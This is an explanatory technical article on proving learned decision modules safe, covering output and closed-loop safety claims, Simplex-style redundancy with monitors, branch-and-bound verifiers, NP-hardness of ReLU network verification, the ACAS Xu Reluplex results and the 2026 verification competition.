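# Proving a learned decision module safe, and using redundancy instead

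## What it would mean to prove that a learned decision module is safe

A learned decision module is a trained neural network whose output selects what a machine does next, such as whether a car steers or brakes, or whether an aircraft climbs or holds its altitude. Instead of a person writing its rules by hand, a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the network, often millions of them, until its choices fit example data. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model of a system meets a stated property for every allowed input. Engineers have long applied it to computer hardware and conventional software. For a learned decision module, the ideal result would be a theorem that its choices can never bring the machine into an unsafe state, meaning a condition of the machine and its surroundings that must never occur, such as a car overlapping an obstacle.

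Researchers have proved theorems of this kind for some small networks, but not for the large networks that process camera images on open roads. Many engineers have turned instead to redundancy, which means providing more than one way to perform a function so that a single failure need not cause an accident. How well redundancy substitutes for a proof depends on what the proof would have established.

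### A car, an obstacle and a network with two units

A car is driving on a straight road towards a stationary obstacle. The state consists of the gap *d* in metres and the speed *v* in metres per second. The action is an acceleration *a*, which can go down to −5 m/s² under full braking. A policy is any rule that turns the available information into an action. A real car has no direct access to *d* and *v*, so the policy has to work out from sensor input, such as a camera image or a set of laser returns, that something is in the way and how far off it is. For now, we assume that the sensors give *d* and *v* exactly.

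A neural network is one way of writing down a policy. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, describe it as a sequence of layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of its inputs, adds constants, and passes the results through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which lets positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. Two such units are enough to drive the car, after a fashion:

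a = −ReLU(2v − d) + ReLU(2v − d − 5)

While the gap is larger than 2v metres, both units output zero and the car keeps a constant speed. As the gap shrinks below that, the first unit's output grows and the car brakes harder. Once 2v − d reaches 5, the second unit cancels any further increase and the command stays at −5.

The action then changes the state, which determines the next input. Braking lowers *v*, *d* shrinks as the car rolls closer, and the network receives the new values. The network and the physical system form a closed loop.

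### Three claims that all go by the name of safety

The most modest claim concerns the network's output alone. In the form that Liu and colleagues use, it reads:

for all inputs x in a set X, the output f(x) lies in a set Y.

The sets X and Y make up the specification, which states exactly which inputs are allowed and what behaviour is required. The little network satisfies the specification that the output is full braking for all *d* and *v* with 2v − d ≥ 5. The proof takes one line, because both units are then active and the terms in *d* and *v* cancel, leaving −5.

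The car can still crash even though this looks like a safety property. If it arrives at 20 m/s, it starts to brake 40 metres from the obstacle, which is exactly the distance that full braking needs from that speed (v²/2b, with b = 5). But it takes about a third of a second to reach full braking, and by then it is doing 19 m/s and needs 36 metres to stop, with only 33 left. It hits the obstacle at about 5.5 m/s (20 km/h). If the 2 is changed to a 3 in both units, the car arrives at the same speed and creeps up to the obstacle without touching it. An output proof of the same form holds for both networks.

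An output claim doesn't cover what happens after the output, including how the car responds, how often the network decides, and which input comes next. Liu and colleagues list closed-loop safety among the topics outside their survey. Many published proofs concern local robustness, the property that a network's answer stays the same for all inputs within a small distance of a given input. If the network overlooks an obstacle in the given image, local robustness means only that it also overlooks the obstacle in neighbouring images. Other output claims can relate more directly to driving. In *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (2017), Cheng, Diehl and colleagues set out to guarantee that a motion predictor for motorways never suggests moving to the right lane when another vehicle is on the right. This guarantee is worth proving, but it doesn't cover what the other vehicle does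 a second later.

The claim that people usually have in mind is about the closed loop:

for all starting states in a set S, and for all later times t, the state at time t is not unsafe.

For the car, the unsafe states are those with d < 0. A proof has to cover every future of every starting state. One way to do this is to find an invariant, a set of states that the system never leaves once inside. In *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement*, Kobayashi, Bondu and Ishikawa (2024) use the invariant that a car that must stop at a target point always has a remaining distance of at least v²/2b. A controller that preserves this inequality at every step cannot overrun the target. The network with the 2 violates it at 20 m/s, which leads to the crash.

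The closed-loop claim covers only what the model of the world includes. In the model, the brakes deliver 5 m/s², the obstacle stays put, and the sensors report the true gap. On ice, the real brakes will not deliver that deceleration. *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, a forum essay that defends this kind of proof, concedes that nobody verifies that Newtonian physics is correct, only that the car will not crash in some situation if it is correct.

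No proof can show that the real machine will never have an accident, if only because another driver can hit a car stopped at a red light. Designers of driving rules have therefore promised less. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed a mathematical model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. According to *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018), the model aims to prevent only accidents for which the car itself would be to blame. This is a closed-loop claim that includes assumptions about other road users.

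The forum essay presents this as encouraging. It argues that a proof that the car obeys such rules whenever its sensors are right, combined with ordinary engineering figures for how often the sensors fail, puts a provable bound on the car's risk. That seems fair, but the bound is only as good as the sensor figures, which come from measurement. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that output proofs give practical assurance only when someone connects them to the requirements of the whole system and to assumptions about its environment.

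### Why tests do not add up to "for all"

Both formulas above begin with "for all", but testing checks one case at a time. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) calculated how long testing every case would take for one small component, a circuit in a computer at his university that multiplied two 27-bit integers. There are 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, and at some tens of microseconds each, the complete test would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a negligible fraction of these multiplications in its working life, but nobody could know in advance which ones, so all of them had to be right. Dijkstra concluded that tests can show the presence of bugs but never their absence.

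The multiplier's inputs came to 54 bits. A greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, at one byte per pixel, comes to 80,000.

*Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, an essay on Dijkstra's remark, describes an exception: when a function has finitely many inputs and someone tries them all, the test is a proof. The two-unit network nearly qualifies. If its sensors report distance in steps of 10 centimetres up to 100 metres, and speed in steps of 0.1 m/s up to 20 m/s, it can receive about 200,000 inputs. A laptop could easily test them all, but that would still prove only an output claim.

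Testing has one advantage over proof, because a drive on a real road includes real ice and pedestrians whether or not anyone thought to model them. But the evidence is statistical, and demonstrating a very low accident rate takes a very large number of hours.

### Why conventional software is easier to prove

Dijkstra's solution was to reason from the mechanism's internal structure instead of treating it as a black box. Every weight in a neural network can also be read, which makes verification possible, but the network's structure helps little with the proof.

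Dijkstra's *Concern for Correctness as a Guiding Principle for Program Composition* (1970) gives a small example of structure that helps. The fragment "if x < 0 then x := −x" has a short description, "replace x by its absolute value", and anyone reasoning about the rest of the program can use the description and forget the fragment. He argued that the reasoning stays manageable only if the cases to distinguish add up instead of multiplying. In a ReLU network they multiply, because each unit is either active or at zero, so *n* units allow up to 2ⁿ combinations. The two-unit network has four, one of which can never occur. For 300 units the upper limit is a number with 91 digits, and no group of units has a short description that a reader could use in its place. The multiplying cases are also why verification algorithms have exponential running time.

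The order of work also differs from that of a conventional safety-critical project, where the specification comes before the code and certifiers expect developers to trace each requirement to the lines that implement it and to test the program's branches. Cheng and colleagues found that neither practice carries over to neural networks. No single weight implements a given requirement, the number of branches grows exponentially with the number of ReLU units, and much of the specification exists only implicitly, in the training data. Dijkstra had warned that anyone who finishes a program and then tries to prove it correct will have severe trouble, and he advised developing the program and proof together. Ordinary training doesn't allow this, because it produces weights without an argument for why they work.

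He also answered a complaint that people still make, that proof is impractical because nobody knows exactly what the program should do. He wrote that people who say this confuse "exact" with "complete". A set of requirements can be incomplete even though some of them are exact. For example, no one can write down everything that a good driver does, but "never overlap an obstacle" is exact. The closed-loop claim therefore remains a possible goal. The distinction helps less with output claims about cameras, because "all images that show an obstacle within 40 metres" has no formula in terms of pixels.

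### What a verifier can answer

A verifier is a program that takes a network and a specification and tries to prove that the network has the specified property. It can report that the property holds, that it is violated, or that the result is "unknown". A report of a violation ideally includes a counterexample, which is an allowed input on which the property fails. A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proven. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns either a proof or a counterexample.

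The two-unit network shows how a verifier can be sound without being complete. When the speed is 20 m/s and the gap is between 30 and 35 metres, the first unit gives a value between 5 and 10 and the second a value between 0 and 5. A verifier that tracks these ranges separately can conclude only that the acceleration is between −10 and 0. The true value is −5 throughout, but the verifier doesn't account for the units rising and falling together, so it must return "unknown". Soundness matters more for safety because a false proof may lead to a death, while an "unknown" leads to more work. But a verifier must also be able to prove some properties to be useful, since one that always returned "unknown" would still be sound.

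### Redundancy, and two meanings of "decision module"

The simplest form of redundancy is replication, in which identical copies do the same job and the system compares their results. It protects against a failing chip or a corrupted memory cell in one copy, but not against a mistake that all the copies contain. Three copies of the faulty two-unit network would all choose the action that leads to the crash. Bansal, Yu and colleagues (2022) note in *Synergistic Redundancy* that copies of driving software that run the same algorithms have the same algorithmic faults. When several redundant parts fail from one shared cause, engineers call it a common-cause failure.

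The usual defence is diversity, which means redundancy whose parts differ in design, data or sensors and are therefore less likely to fail together. For example, a vehicle can find its position by both satellite and inertial navigation. *GURU* (2026), a proposal for AI agents in mission-critical engineering, reports that experience with digital control in nuclear plants supports this approach. The dominant common-cause concern there, according to the proposal, is software faults shared by every identical copy, and design diversity is the established defence. Only measurement can show whether two neural networks trained on similar data differ enough to count as diverse.

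Another approach, monitoring with a fallback, assumes that the network will sometimes be wrong. A monitor checks at run time whether an action or a state is acceptable, and if it is not, a simpler controller takes over. For the car, the monitor could check that the gap stays above v²/2b plus a margin for the delay between decisions, and the fallback could brake fully. Both can be designed without knowing the network's weights. The general practice is called runtime assurance, and its best-known version is the Simplex architecture.

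The term "decision module" can mislead readers of this literature. Bansal and colleagues use it for the simple component that switches between the two controllers, as do Kobayashi and colleagues, who shorten it to DM. In *GURU*, the decision module is a rules engine. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) calls the switching component a safety monitor or runtime monitor. In Simplex papers, then, a "verified decision module" is a small switch that someone has proved correct. The learned decision module, the neural network that picks the action, appears there as the "advanced" or "high-performance" controller, which nobody has verified.

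### The thesis

The case for redundancy usually rests on the argument that proving the network safe is infeasible in practice, so safety must come from the architecture. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) call machine-learning components "inherently unverifiable", judge that network verification does not scale to the large networks in modern autonomous vehicles, and pair the network with a safety layer that tolerates its faults at run time. Zheng and colleagues are more guarded. They see severe problems of scale and specification in verifying large models directly, and would concentrate formal reasoning on the parts where people can state and check what correct means. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues identify the same two obstacles for networks that work from camera images: the inputs are hard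 to describe as constraints, and the networks can have millions of neurons.

"Inherently" is too strong, because proofs exist for the two-unit network and for much larger ones. The claim about scale is empirical, and whether it holds depends on the size and type of the network, the property to be proved, and the year the claim is made.

An architecture with a monitor and a fallback still requires a proof, but for a smaller component. The fallback must be able to reach a safe state from wherever it takes over, which is again a closed-loop claim that depends on a model of the world. The monitor also needs a measurement of the distance to the obstacle. If that measurement comes only from another neural network reading a camera image, the system again depends on an unproven component. An architecture that relies on several diverse networks has no such proof, and its safety case depends on how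 often the networks fail at the same time.

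## How a verifier proves a property of a neural network, and why the cost can grow exponentially

To prove an output claim, a verifier shows that no counterexample exists. It negates the property, adds the limits on the allowed inputs, and checks whether any input satisfies all of these conditions. The annual competition for such tools has made this the standard format. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, each specification there defines a counterexample, and a tool proves the property by showing that none exists.

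A network with a single input is small enough to verify by hand. The following one is only an illustration and doesn't control anything:

z = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5), for x between −1 and 1

The property is that z never exceeds 0.6, so a counterexample would be an x in this range with z > 0.6. A plot shows that the output is 0 for negative x, rises to 0.5 at x = 0.5, and falls back to 0 at x = 1, so there is no counterexample. Nobody can plot a network with hundreds of inputs, so a verifier has to rule out counterexamples by calculation.

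### Bounding every neuron

The verifier first computes lower and upper bounds on each unit's input, starting from the network's input range and moving forward layer by layer. This is called bound propagation. In the example, the first unit receives x, which is between −1 and 1, so its output is between 0 and 1. The second receives x − 0.5, which is between −1.5 and 0.5, so its output is between 0 and 0.5. These ranges allow z to be as high as 1, when the first unit's output is at its maximum and the second's is at its minimum. This is above 0.6, so interval bounds alone don't prove the property.

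As with the braking network, separate ranges don't capture the link between the units' outputs. The first unit outputs 1 only at x = 1, where the second outputs 0.5.

Even when this pass doesn't prove the property, it makes the next steps easier. In a larger network, it usually finds some units that receive only positive numbers or only negative ones. Such a unit always passes its input on unchanged or always outputs 0, so the verifier can treat it as linear. The difficult units are the undecided ones, whose input range includes both positive and negative numbers. In the example, both units are undecided.

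### Relaxing the undecided units

The graph of a ReLU has a bend at zero. For an undecided unit, the verifier replaces the graph with a region enclosed by straight lines. Let *a* be the output of the first unit. Its lines are

a ≥ 0, a ≥ x, and a ≤ (x + 1)/2.

The third line joins the two ends of the graph, from (−1, 0) to (1, 1). The three lines enclose a triangle that contains every value the unit can produce, along with many that it can't. This is the linear relaxation. For the second unit's output *b*, only the lower lines b ≥ 0 and b ≥ x − 0.5 matter, because *b* enters z with a minus sign. Together they give

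z ≤ (x + 1)/2 − 2·max(0, x − 0.5).

The right-hand side has a maximum of 0.75, at x = 0.5. This bound is tighter than 1, but still not below 0.6.

Finding the best bound under such constraints is a linear program, an optimisation problem whose objective and constraints are all linear. Good algorithms exist for linear programs, but solving thousands of them for a large network is slow. The tool α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, instead carries linear bounds through the network on a graphics processor. It must choose one lower line for each undecided unit, and the choice affects how tight the final bound is. In the example, b ≥ 0 gives z ≤ 1, and b ≥ x − 0.5 gives z ≤ 3. The line b ≥ (x − 0.5)/4 is also valid, and it makes the terms in x cancel, giving z ≤ 0.75, which is as tight as the bound from the whole triangle. Ladner and colleagues report that the tool improves its bounds by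 gradient ascent, a method of small repeated adjustments similar to the one used to train networks.

### Splitting into cases

The relaxation includes values that the network can't produce, so the property may still hold despite the bound of 0.75. The verifier therefore splits the problem at the bend of an undecided unit. Splitting the first unit at x = 0 gives two cases.

- For x ≤ 0, the first unit outputs 0. The second receives at most −0.5, so it also outputs 0, and z = 0.
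- For x ≥ 0, the first unit outputs exactly x. The bound becomes z ≤ x − 2·max(0, x − 0.5), which is at most 0.5.

Both limits are below 0.6 and the two cases cover every allowed input, so the verifier has proven the property without splitting the second unit. If the property had been z ≤ 0.4, the second case would have given x = 0.5 as a possible counterexample, and running the network on that input would have confirmed it. Grese and Pasareanu note in *Verification of the learned model*, guidance for engineers, that developers can use such counterexamples to retrain the network.

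This method is called branch and bound. The verifier closes a case when its bound is good enough to prove the property there, and otherwise splits the case again. If splitting continues until no undecided units are left, each remaining case is a linear program with an exact answer, so the method is complete.

Splitting a unit in the first layer directly narrows the range of inputs. Splitting a deeper unit adds a condition on a sum of many other units. Earlier bound propagation could not make full use of such conditions, so tools went back to linear programs. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and Xu, 2021) solved this by giving the splits adjustable parameters and optimising them along with the bounds. The paper reported running up to a thousand times as fast as branch and bound with linear programs.

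A verifier can also divide the input range. In the example, plain intervals are enough if the range is split into −1 to 0.6, 0.6 to 0.8, and 0.8 to 1, which give upper limits of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4. This works well for a few inputs, but halving the range of each of *d* inputs gives 2^d pieces, which rules this out for images. The tool PyRAT can split on inputs for small networks and on ReLU units for larger ones (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The same report describes NeuralSAT, which uses clause learning, a technique from logic solvers. When it finds that a combination of unit states is impossible, it records this and skips later cases with the same combination.

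### Mixed-integer and SMT encodings

The older approach is to translate the whole question into the language of a general-purpose solver. Grese and Pasareanu name two such languages. In mixed-integer linear programming, some variables may take only whole values. The first unit of the example gets a switch δ, which is either 0 or 1, and the constraints

a ≥ 0, a ≥ x, a ≤ δ, and a ≤ x + 1 − δ.

The constraints force *a* = x when δ = 1 and *a* = 0 when δ = 0. If the solver temporarily lets δ take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints on *a* and x become exactly the triangle from the linear relaxation. Mixed-integer solvers then branch on the switches, so they do much the same work as a specialised verifier. α,β-CROWN itself uses this encoding for smaller networks.

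The other language is satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which combines logic with arithmetic. In SMT, the unit is written as "either x ≥ 0 and a = x, or x < 0 and a = 0", and the solver must choose a side of each "or". *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains that linear programming can easily handle everything in a network except the activation functions. The "or" statements make the search grow exponentially.

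### How many cases there can be

Bound propagation lowers the earlier limit of 2ⁿ patterns of active and inactive units, because *n* now counts only the undecided units. The number of inputs also limits the count. In a network with *d* inputs and *h* hidden layers of *w* units each, the number of regions on which the output is linear grows at most in proportion to w^(h·d), according to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025). For five inputs and six layers of 50 units, this is about 10⁵¹, compared with 10⁹⁰ patterns for 300 units. Even 10⁵¹ regions are far too many to check one at a time.

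A better algorithm might avoid most of the cases. There is strong theoretical evidence, however, that no algorithm can do so for every network.

### Turning a logic puzzle into a network

A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check fast, meaning in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete. A fast algorithm for any of them would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP, and most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists.

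Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, argued that finding a counterexample in a ReLU network is NP-complete. Their proof turns a standard logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found two errors in the proof and repaired both. Their version needs only one hidden layer.

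Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for true. Each clause becomes one unit. For "A or B or not C", the unit is

ReLU(1 − A − B − (1 − C)) = ReLU(C − A − B).

The unit outputs 1 when A and B are false and C is true, which is the only combination that violates the clause, and 0 for the other seven combinations. The sum of these units' outputs is the number of violated clauses.

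This works only if the inputs are exactly 0 or 1, and a network also accepts fractions. A clause unit outputs 0 if each of its three terms has the value 1/3, even though none of them is true. Katz and colleagues added a component that was supposed to exclude fractions, but Sälzer and Lange showed that it admits every value between 0 and 1. Their replacement uses two units per variable, ReLU(x − ½) + ReLU(½ − x), which together compute the distance of x from ½. Between 0 and 1, this distance reaches its maximum of ½ only at the two ends. The network's output is then

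y = (sum of all distances from ½) − (sum of all clause units).

With *n* variables, y can reach n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and no clause is violated. So the property "y is always below n/2" is true exactly when the puzzle has no solution. The network has 2n units for the variables and one for each clause, so it is hardly larger than the puzzle. Any verifier that could quickly decide this property for all such networks could also solve 3-SAT quickly.

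The other error was that Katz and colleagues used the counterexample itself as the certificate without showing that it could always be written with a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead used the list of which units are active, because fixing that list leaves only a linear program to solve. Verification therefore also takes polynomial time if the number of ReLU units stays below a fixed limit.

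A single bad input is a short proof that a property fails. Safety engineers want to prove that a property holds, but researchers do not expect a short proof of this to exist in every case, and branch and bound may have to produce a very long list of closed cases.

### Simple networks can be hard too

Several later results show that hard cases don't require an unusual or complicated network. Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem remains hard with one hidden layer and one output. A separate construction with more layers shows that it is hard even when the weights and constants take only three values: one negative, one positive and zero.

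Verification can also be hard when a network has few inputs. If the numbers of inputs and layers are fixed, checking every linear region takes polynomial time, but the exponent grows with both numbers. Froese and colleagues showed that this brute-force method is essentially the best possible in general, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used conjecture that 3-SAT requires exponential time.

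*Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, October 2026) gives the most extreme result, for networks with a single input and many very narrow layers. Verifying these networks is NP-complete even with four units per layer. The construction packs a list of true and false values into the digits of one number, which the layers read one digit at a time. Verification is easy with one unit per layer, and the cases of two and three units remain open when the input can be any number between 0 and 1.

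### Reluplex and the ACAS Xu networks

Before 2017, verifiers designed for neural networks could handle only very small ones, for example with 10 to 20 hidden units. Katz and colleagues tested their new verifier, Reluplex, on 45 networks with 300 hidden units each. The networks belonged to an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Its developers had stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. The networks that could replace the table needed less than 3 MB.

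Seven quantities describe an encounter with another aircraft, the intruder. Five are inputs to each network: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its relative heading, and the two aircraft's speeds. The other two are the previous advisory, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, which the developers divided into nine values. They trained one network for each of the 45 combinations. Each network scores five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. Earlier certification work included tests in 1.5 million simulated encounters.

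Reluplex extends the simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programs (unrelated to the Simplex architecture). It represents each ReLU by two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and at first allows their values to violate the ReLU function. It then repairs the violations by adjusting one variable or the other, and splits on a unit only after repairing it five times. Every split tightens the bounds on other units. The Reluplex team often found that splitting on about 10% of the units was enough to decide the rest.

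They checked ten properties. The hours in the table are totals over all the networks for which Reluplex reached an answer.

| Property | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: the clear-of-conflict score is at most 1500 | 45 | 41 proven, 4 timed out | 109.6 |
| 2. Same encounter: clear of conflict never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proven, 35 counterexamples | 23.0 |
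| 3. Intruder directly ahead and approaching: never clear of conflict | 42 | all proven | 7.8 |
| 4. Intruder directly ahead, moving away but slower: never clear of conflict | 42 | all proven | 3.5 |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | proven | 5.4 |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: clear of conflict | 1 | proven | 50.1 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timed out | – |
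| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": clear of conflict or weak left | 1 | counterexample | 11.1 |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": strong left | 1 | proven | 27.7 |
| 10. Intruder far away, in another network: clear of conflict | 1 | proven | 5.5 |

The recorded times add up to about ten days. The team judged the counterexamples to property 2 acceptable because the networks strongly tend to repeat the previous advisory. The counterexample to property 8 revealed a real disagreement between the network and the lookup table. Simulations had also shown this disagreement, and the developers planned to correct it by retraining.

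All the networks are the same size, but running times differ greatly, partly because the input regions differ in size. Property 3 covers distances between 1,500 and 1,800 feet within a narrow angle, and took about 11 minutes per network. Property 6 covers distances from 12,000 to 62,000 feet in most directions, and took two days for one network. Property 7 allows every direction and heading, and Reluplex did not finish. Local robustness proofs also take longer for larger regions. At one test point, a proof for a radius of 0.1 took four hours, while a radius of 0.01 took six seconds.

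These are all claims about the network's output, so none guarantees that following the advice avoids a collision. Reluplex also used rounded floating-point arithmetic to save time, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that their checks on rounding errors did not guarantee that the proofs were sound.

### Does NP-complete mean impractical?

NP-completeness describes only the worst cases, so it does not show that verification is impractical. A single family of very hard networks is enough to make the problem NP-complete, even if every network that anyone trains is easy to verify. 3-SAT is the standard example of an NP-complete problem, yet Katz and colleagues point out that SAT and SMT solvers often perform reasonably well in practice.

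Their own experiments support this. Property 1 took about 37,000 splits per network, a tiny fraction of the 10⁹⁰ possible patterns. For all ten properties, the chains of nested splits stayed far shorter than 300. How soon the exponential growth appears also depends on the tool. On eight simple questions about two of the networks, with a limit of four hours each, Reluplex answered every one within 93 seconds. The commercial solver Gurobi answered three in about a second each and timed out on the rest. They found from its logs that those three were the ones it could answer without splitting into cases.

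*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that verification can remain hard even when small random noise is added to every weight. We therefore cannot guarantee fast verification in general by arguing that hard networks depend on exact coincidences among the weights, and that trained networks are unlikely to have them. A similar argument does explain why the simplex method is fast in practice despite its bad worst cases. The paper again builds networks from 3-SAT puzzles, with such a large gap between safe and unsafe outputs that adding random noise of about 0.0005 to every weight almost never changes the answer. Under a standard assumption about randomised algorithms, no sound and complete verifier can be fast on average over the noise for every such network. Soltanalian adds that the theorem does not show that typical trained networks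 are hard to verify.

A verifier can also avoid exponential running time by giving up completeness. A single pass of bound propagation is sound and fast even for a large network, but it returns "unknown" more often when its bounds are looser. Froese and colleagues proved that even approximating a network's maximum output within any fixed factor is NP-hard, so there is no general guarantee that the bounds will be tight.

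Therefore, unless some widely held conjectures in complexity theory are false, no verifier can be fast, sound and complete for all networks. Verifying a particular network could still take anywhere from a minute to a century, depending on the network, the property and the tool, and the only way to find out is to run the tool.

### Training networks that are easier to verify

Instead of improving the verifier, developers can make the network easier to verify. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the error on example data. Certified training also adjusts them to reduce a bound of the kind that a verifier calculates, so it favours weights that make the bound low enough to prove the property.

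The illustration shows both the benefit and the cost. Suppose that training multiplies the whole function by 0.6:

z = 0.6·ReLU(x) − 1.2·ReLU(x − 0.5)

Plain intervals now give z ≤ 0.6, which proves the property without splitting. But the peak at x = 0.5 has fallen from 0.5 to 0.3. If 0.5 was the correct answer there, the network has become less accurate, even though the original was already safe. This happens because the bound is loose, and training has to keep the bound, not just the true output, at or below 0.6. With the linear relaxation, a factor of 0.8 would be enough and the peak would be 0.4, but this bound takes more computation at every training step.

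Training can also encourage units to stay clearly active or inactive throughout the input region, which leaves fewer undecided units to split. But a unit that never changes state adds no bend to the output, and the network needs bends to fit complicated data. If both units in the example were decided for all x between −1 and 1, z would be a straight line and could not have a peak at 0.5.

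## What neural network verifiers can handle in 2026, and how far their verdicts can be trusted

Nobody can tell from a network's size alone whether a verifier will finish checking it, so the best evidence comes from running many tools on many networks, as the annual competition does. Kaulen and colleagues report that seven tools completed the 2025 competition. In 2026, eleven teams entered thirteen tools, and Ladner and colleagues ran them all on rented cloud machines of equal cost. Ten of the tools used a machine with one 24 GB graphics card.

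Each task in the competition, called an instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Related instances form a benchmark. The time limits in a benchmark usually add up to no more than six hours, so a benchmark with 200 instances allows an average of under two minutes for each. A tool gets 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample, and nothing for "unknown" or running out of time. It loses 150 points for a wrong answer, which cancels fifteen right ones. The organisers then scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100.

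α,β-CROWN won with 2,344 points out of a possible 2,400. In the regular track, which has 24 benchmarks, it solved 3,164 of 3,373 instances, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. That is 94%, which makes the problem sound almost solved.

### What the 94% consists of

Nearly a third of the instances (1,080) belong to a single benchmark, whose networks are sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters. α,β-CROWN solved all of these instances and 91% of those in the other 23 benchmarks.

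Many of the remaining instances are fairly easy too. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University entered SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool that searches for a counterexample by following the network's gradient and, if that fails, computes bounds without splitting into cases. It solved 1,551 instances, or 46%. One of its purposes is to reveal benchmarks that have become too easy to distinguish between good verifiers.

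Other benchmarks are harder than a random sample. For one based on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the α,β-CROWN team left out every image that CROWN, an older bounding method, could already verify. For the vision transformers, it also left out images for which an attack had found a counterexample. α,β-CROWN solved 123 of the 200 vision transformer instances, all of which were cases that neither CROWN nor the attack had settled.

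Competitors also vote on which benchmarks enter the regular track, and most tune their tools to individual benchmarks. The winning team proposed at least seven of the 24 benchmarks. The results are good for comparing tools, but an engineer can't infer from them how likely a verifier is to succeed on a new network.

In 2017, Reluplex spent about ten days on the ACAS Xu networks and left several questions unanswered. Three tools now solve all 186 instances of the ACAS Xu benchmark within the limit of 116 seconds per instance, and α,β-CROWN often takes about two seconds. Some of the improvement comes from faster hardware.

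How hard a network is to verify can also depend on details that don't affect what it computes. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen built a program, Relusplitter, that rewrites a network to compute the same function with more undecided units. In a benchmark of original and rewritten instances, α,β-CROWN solved all 120, while PyRAT, which came third overall, solved 78%.

### Large networks and small input regions

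Parameter count alone is a poor measure of what a verifier has achieved, because the number of inputs and the size of the input region matter as much. The benchmarks in the table all use collision-avoidance or image networks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Allowed inputs in one instance | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | wide ranges of distance, angle and speed | 186 of 186 |
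| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | each colour value changes by at most 1/255 | 123 of 200 |
| Reduced YOLO (object detector) | much smaller than the original | 8,112 | bounded changes to one image | 66 of 72 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | changes to one image, with radii from 1 to 15 | 36 of 45, all counterexamples |
| MetaRoom (indoor robot camera) | 0.5 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | camera shifts near 0.00001 m or turns near 0.00025° | 99 of 100 |
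| VGG-16 (image classifier) | 138 million | 150,528 | from one changed pixel to changes in all of them | 18 of 18 |

All the instances for the largest network were solved, but the benchmark has only 18, and some of them let only one pixel change. In those, the input region to check has at most three dimensions, one for each colour channel, and a small change to one pixel barely affects the values of most of the network's units. Another benchmark has networks with up to 67 million parameters, but they have only two inputs and most of their weights are zero.

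MetaRoom is closer to what a moving machine needs because its regions come from camera movement, but they are tiny. A shift of up to 0.00001 metres either way covers a fiftieth of a millimetre. At that size, it would take 50,000 instances to cover one metre of travel in one direction through one scene, a distance a car at 20 m/s covers in a twentieth of a second.

The YOLO network is a simplified object detector for images of 52 by 52 pixels. The property to be verified is that at least one predicted box still identifies the same object with enough confidence. A driving engineer might want this property, although images from a car's camera are far larger.

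No tool proved any of the traffic-sign instances. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36, and the other nine remain unresolved. Most weights in the traffic-sign networks are +1 or −1, which saves memory and energy, and their activation function jumps between two values, whereas a ReLU is continuous.

Verifiers' running times have improved more than the size of network they can handle. According to *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), tools based on bounds had already handled networks with up to a million neurons and more than thirty layers, mostly to prove local robustness for images. The largest network in the 2026 competition is still VGG-16, from a 2022 benchmark.

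Memory is one reason. For each unit in a layer, bound propagation may store a coefficient for every unit in an earlier layer. If both layers have 100,000 units, that makes ten billion coefficients, or 40 GB at four bytes each, which is too much for the competition's graphics cards. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) spreads these coefficients over several cards by adapting techniques used to train large models. This helps a verifier fit a larger network into memory, but it doesn't tighten loose bounds.

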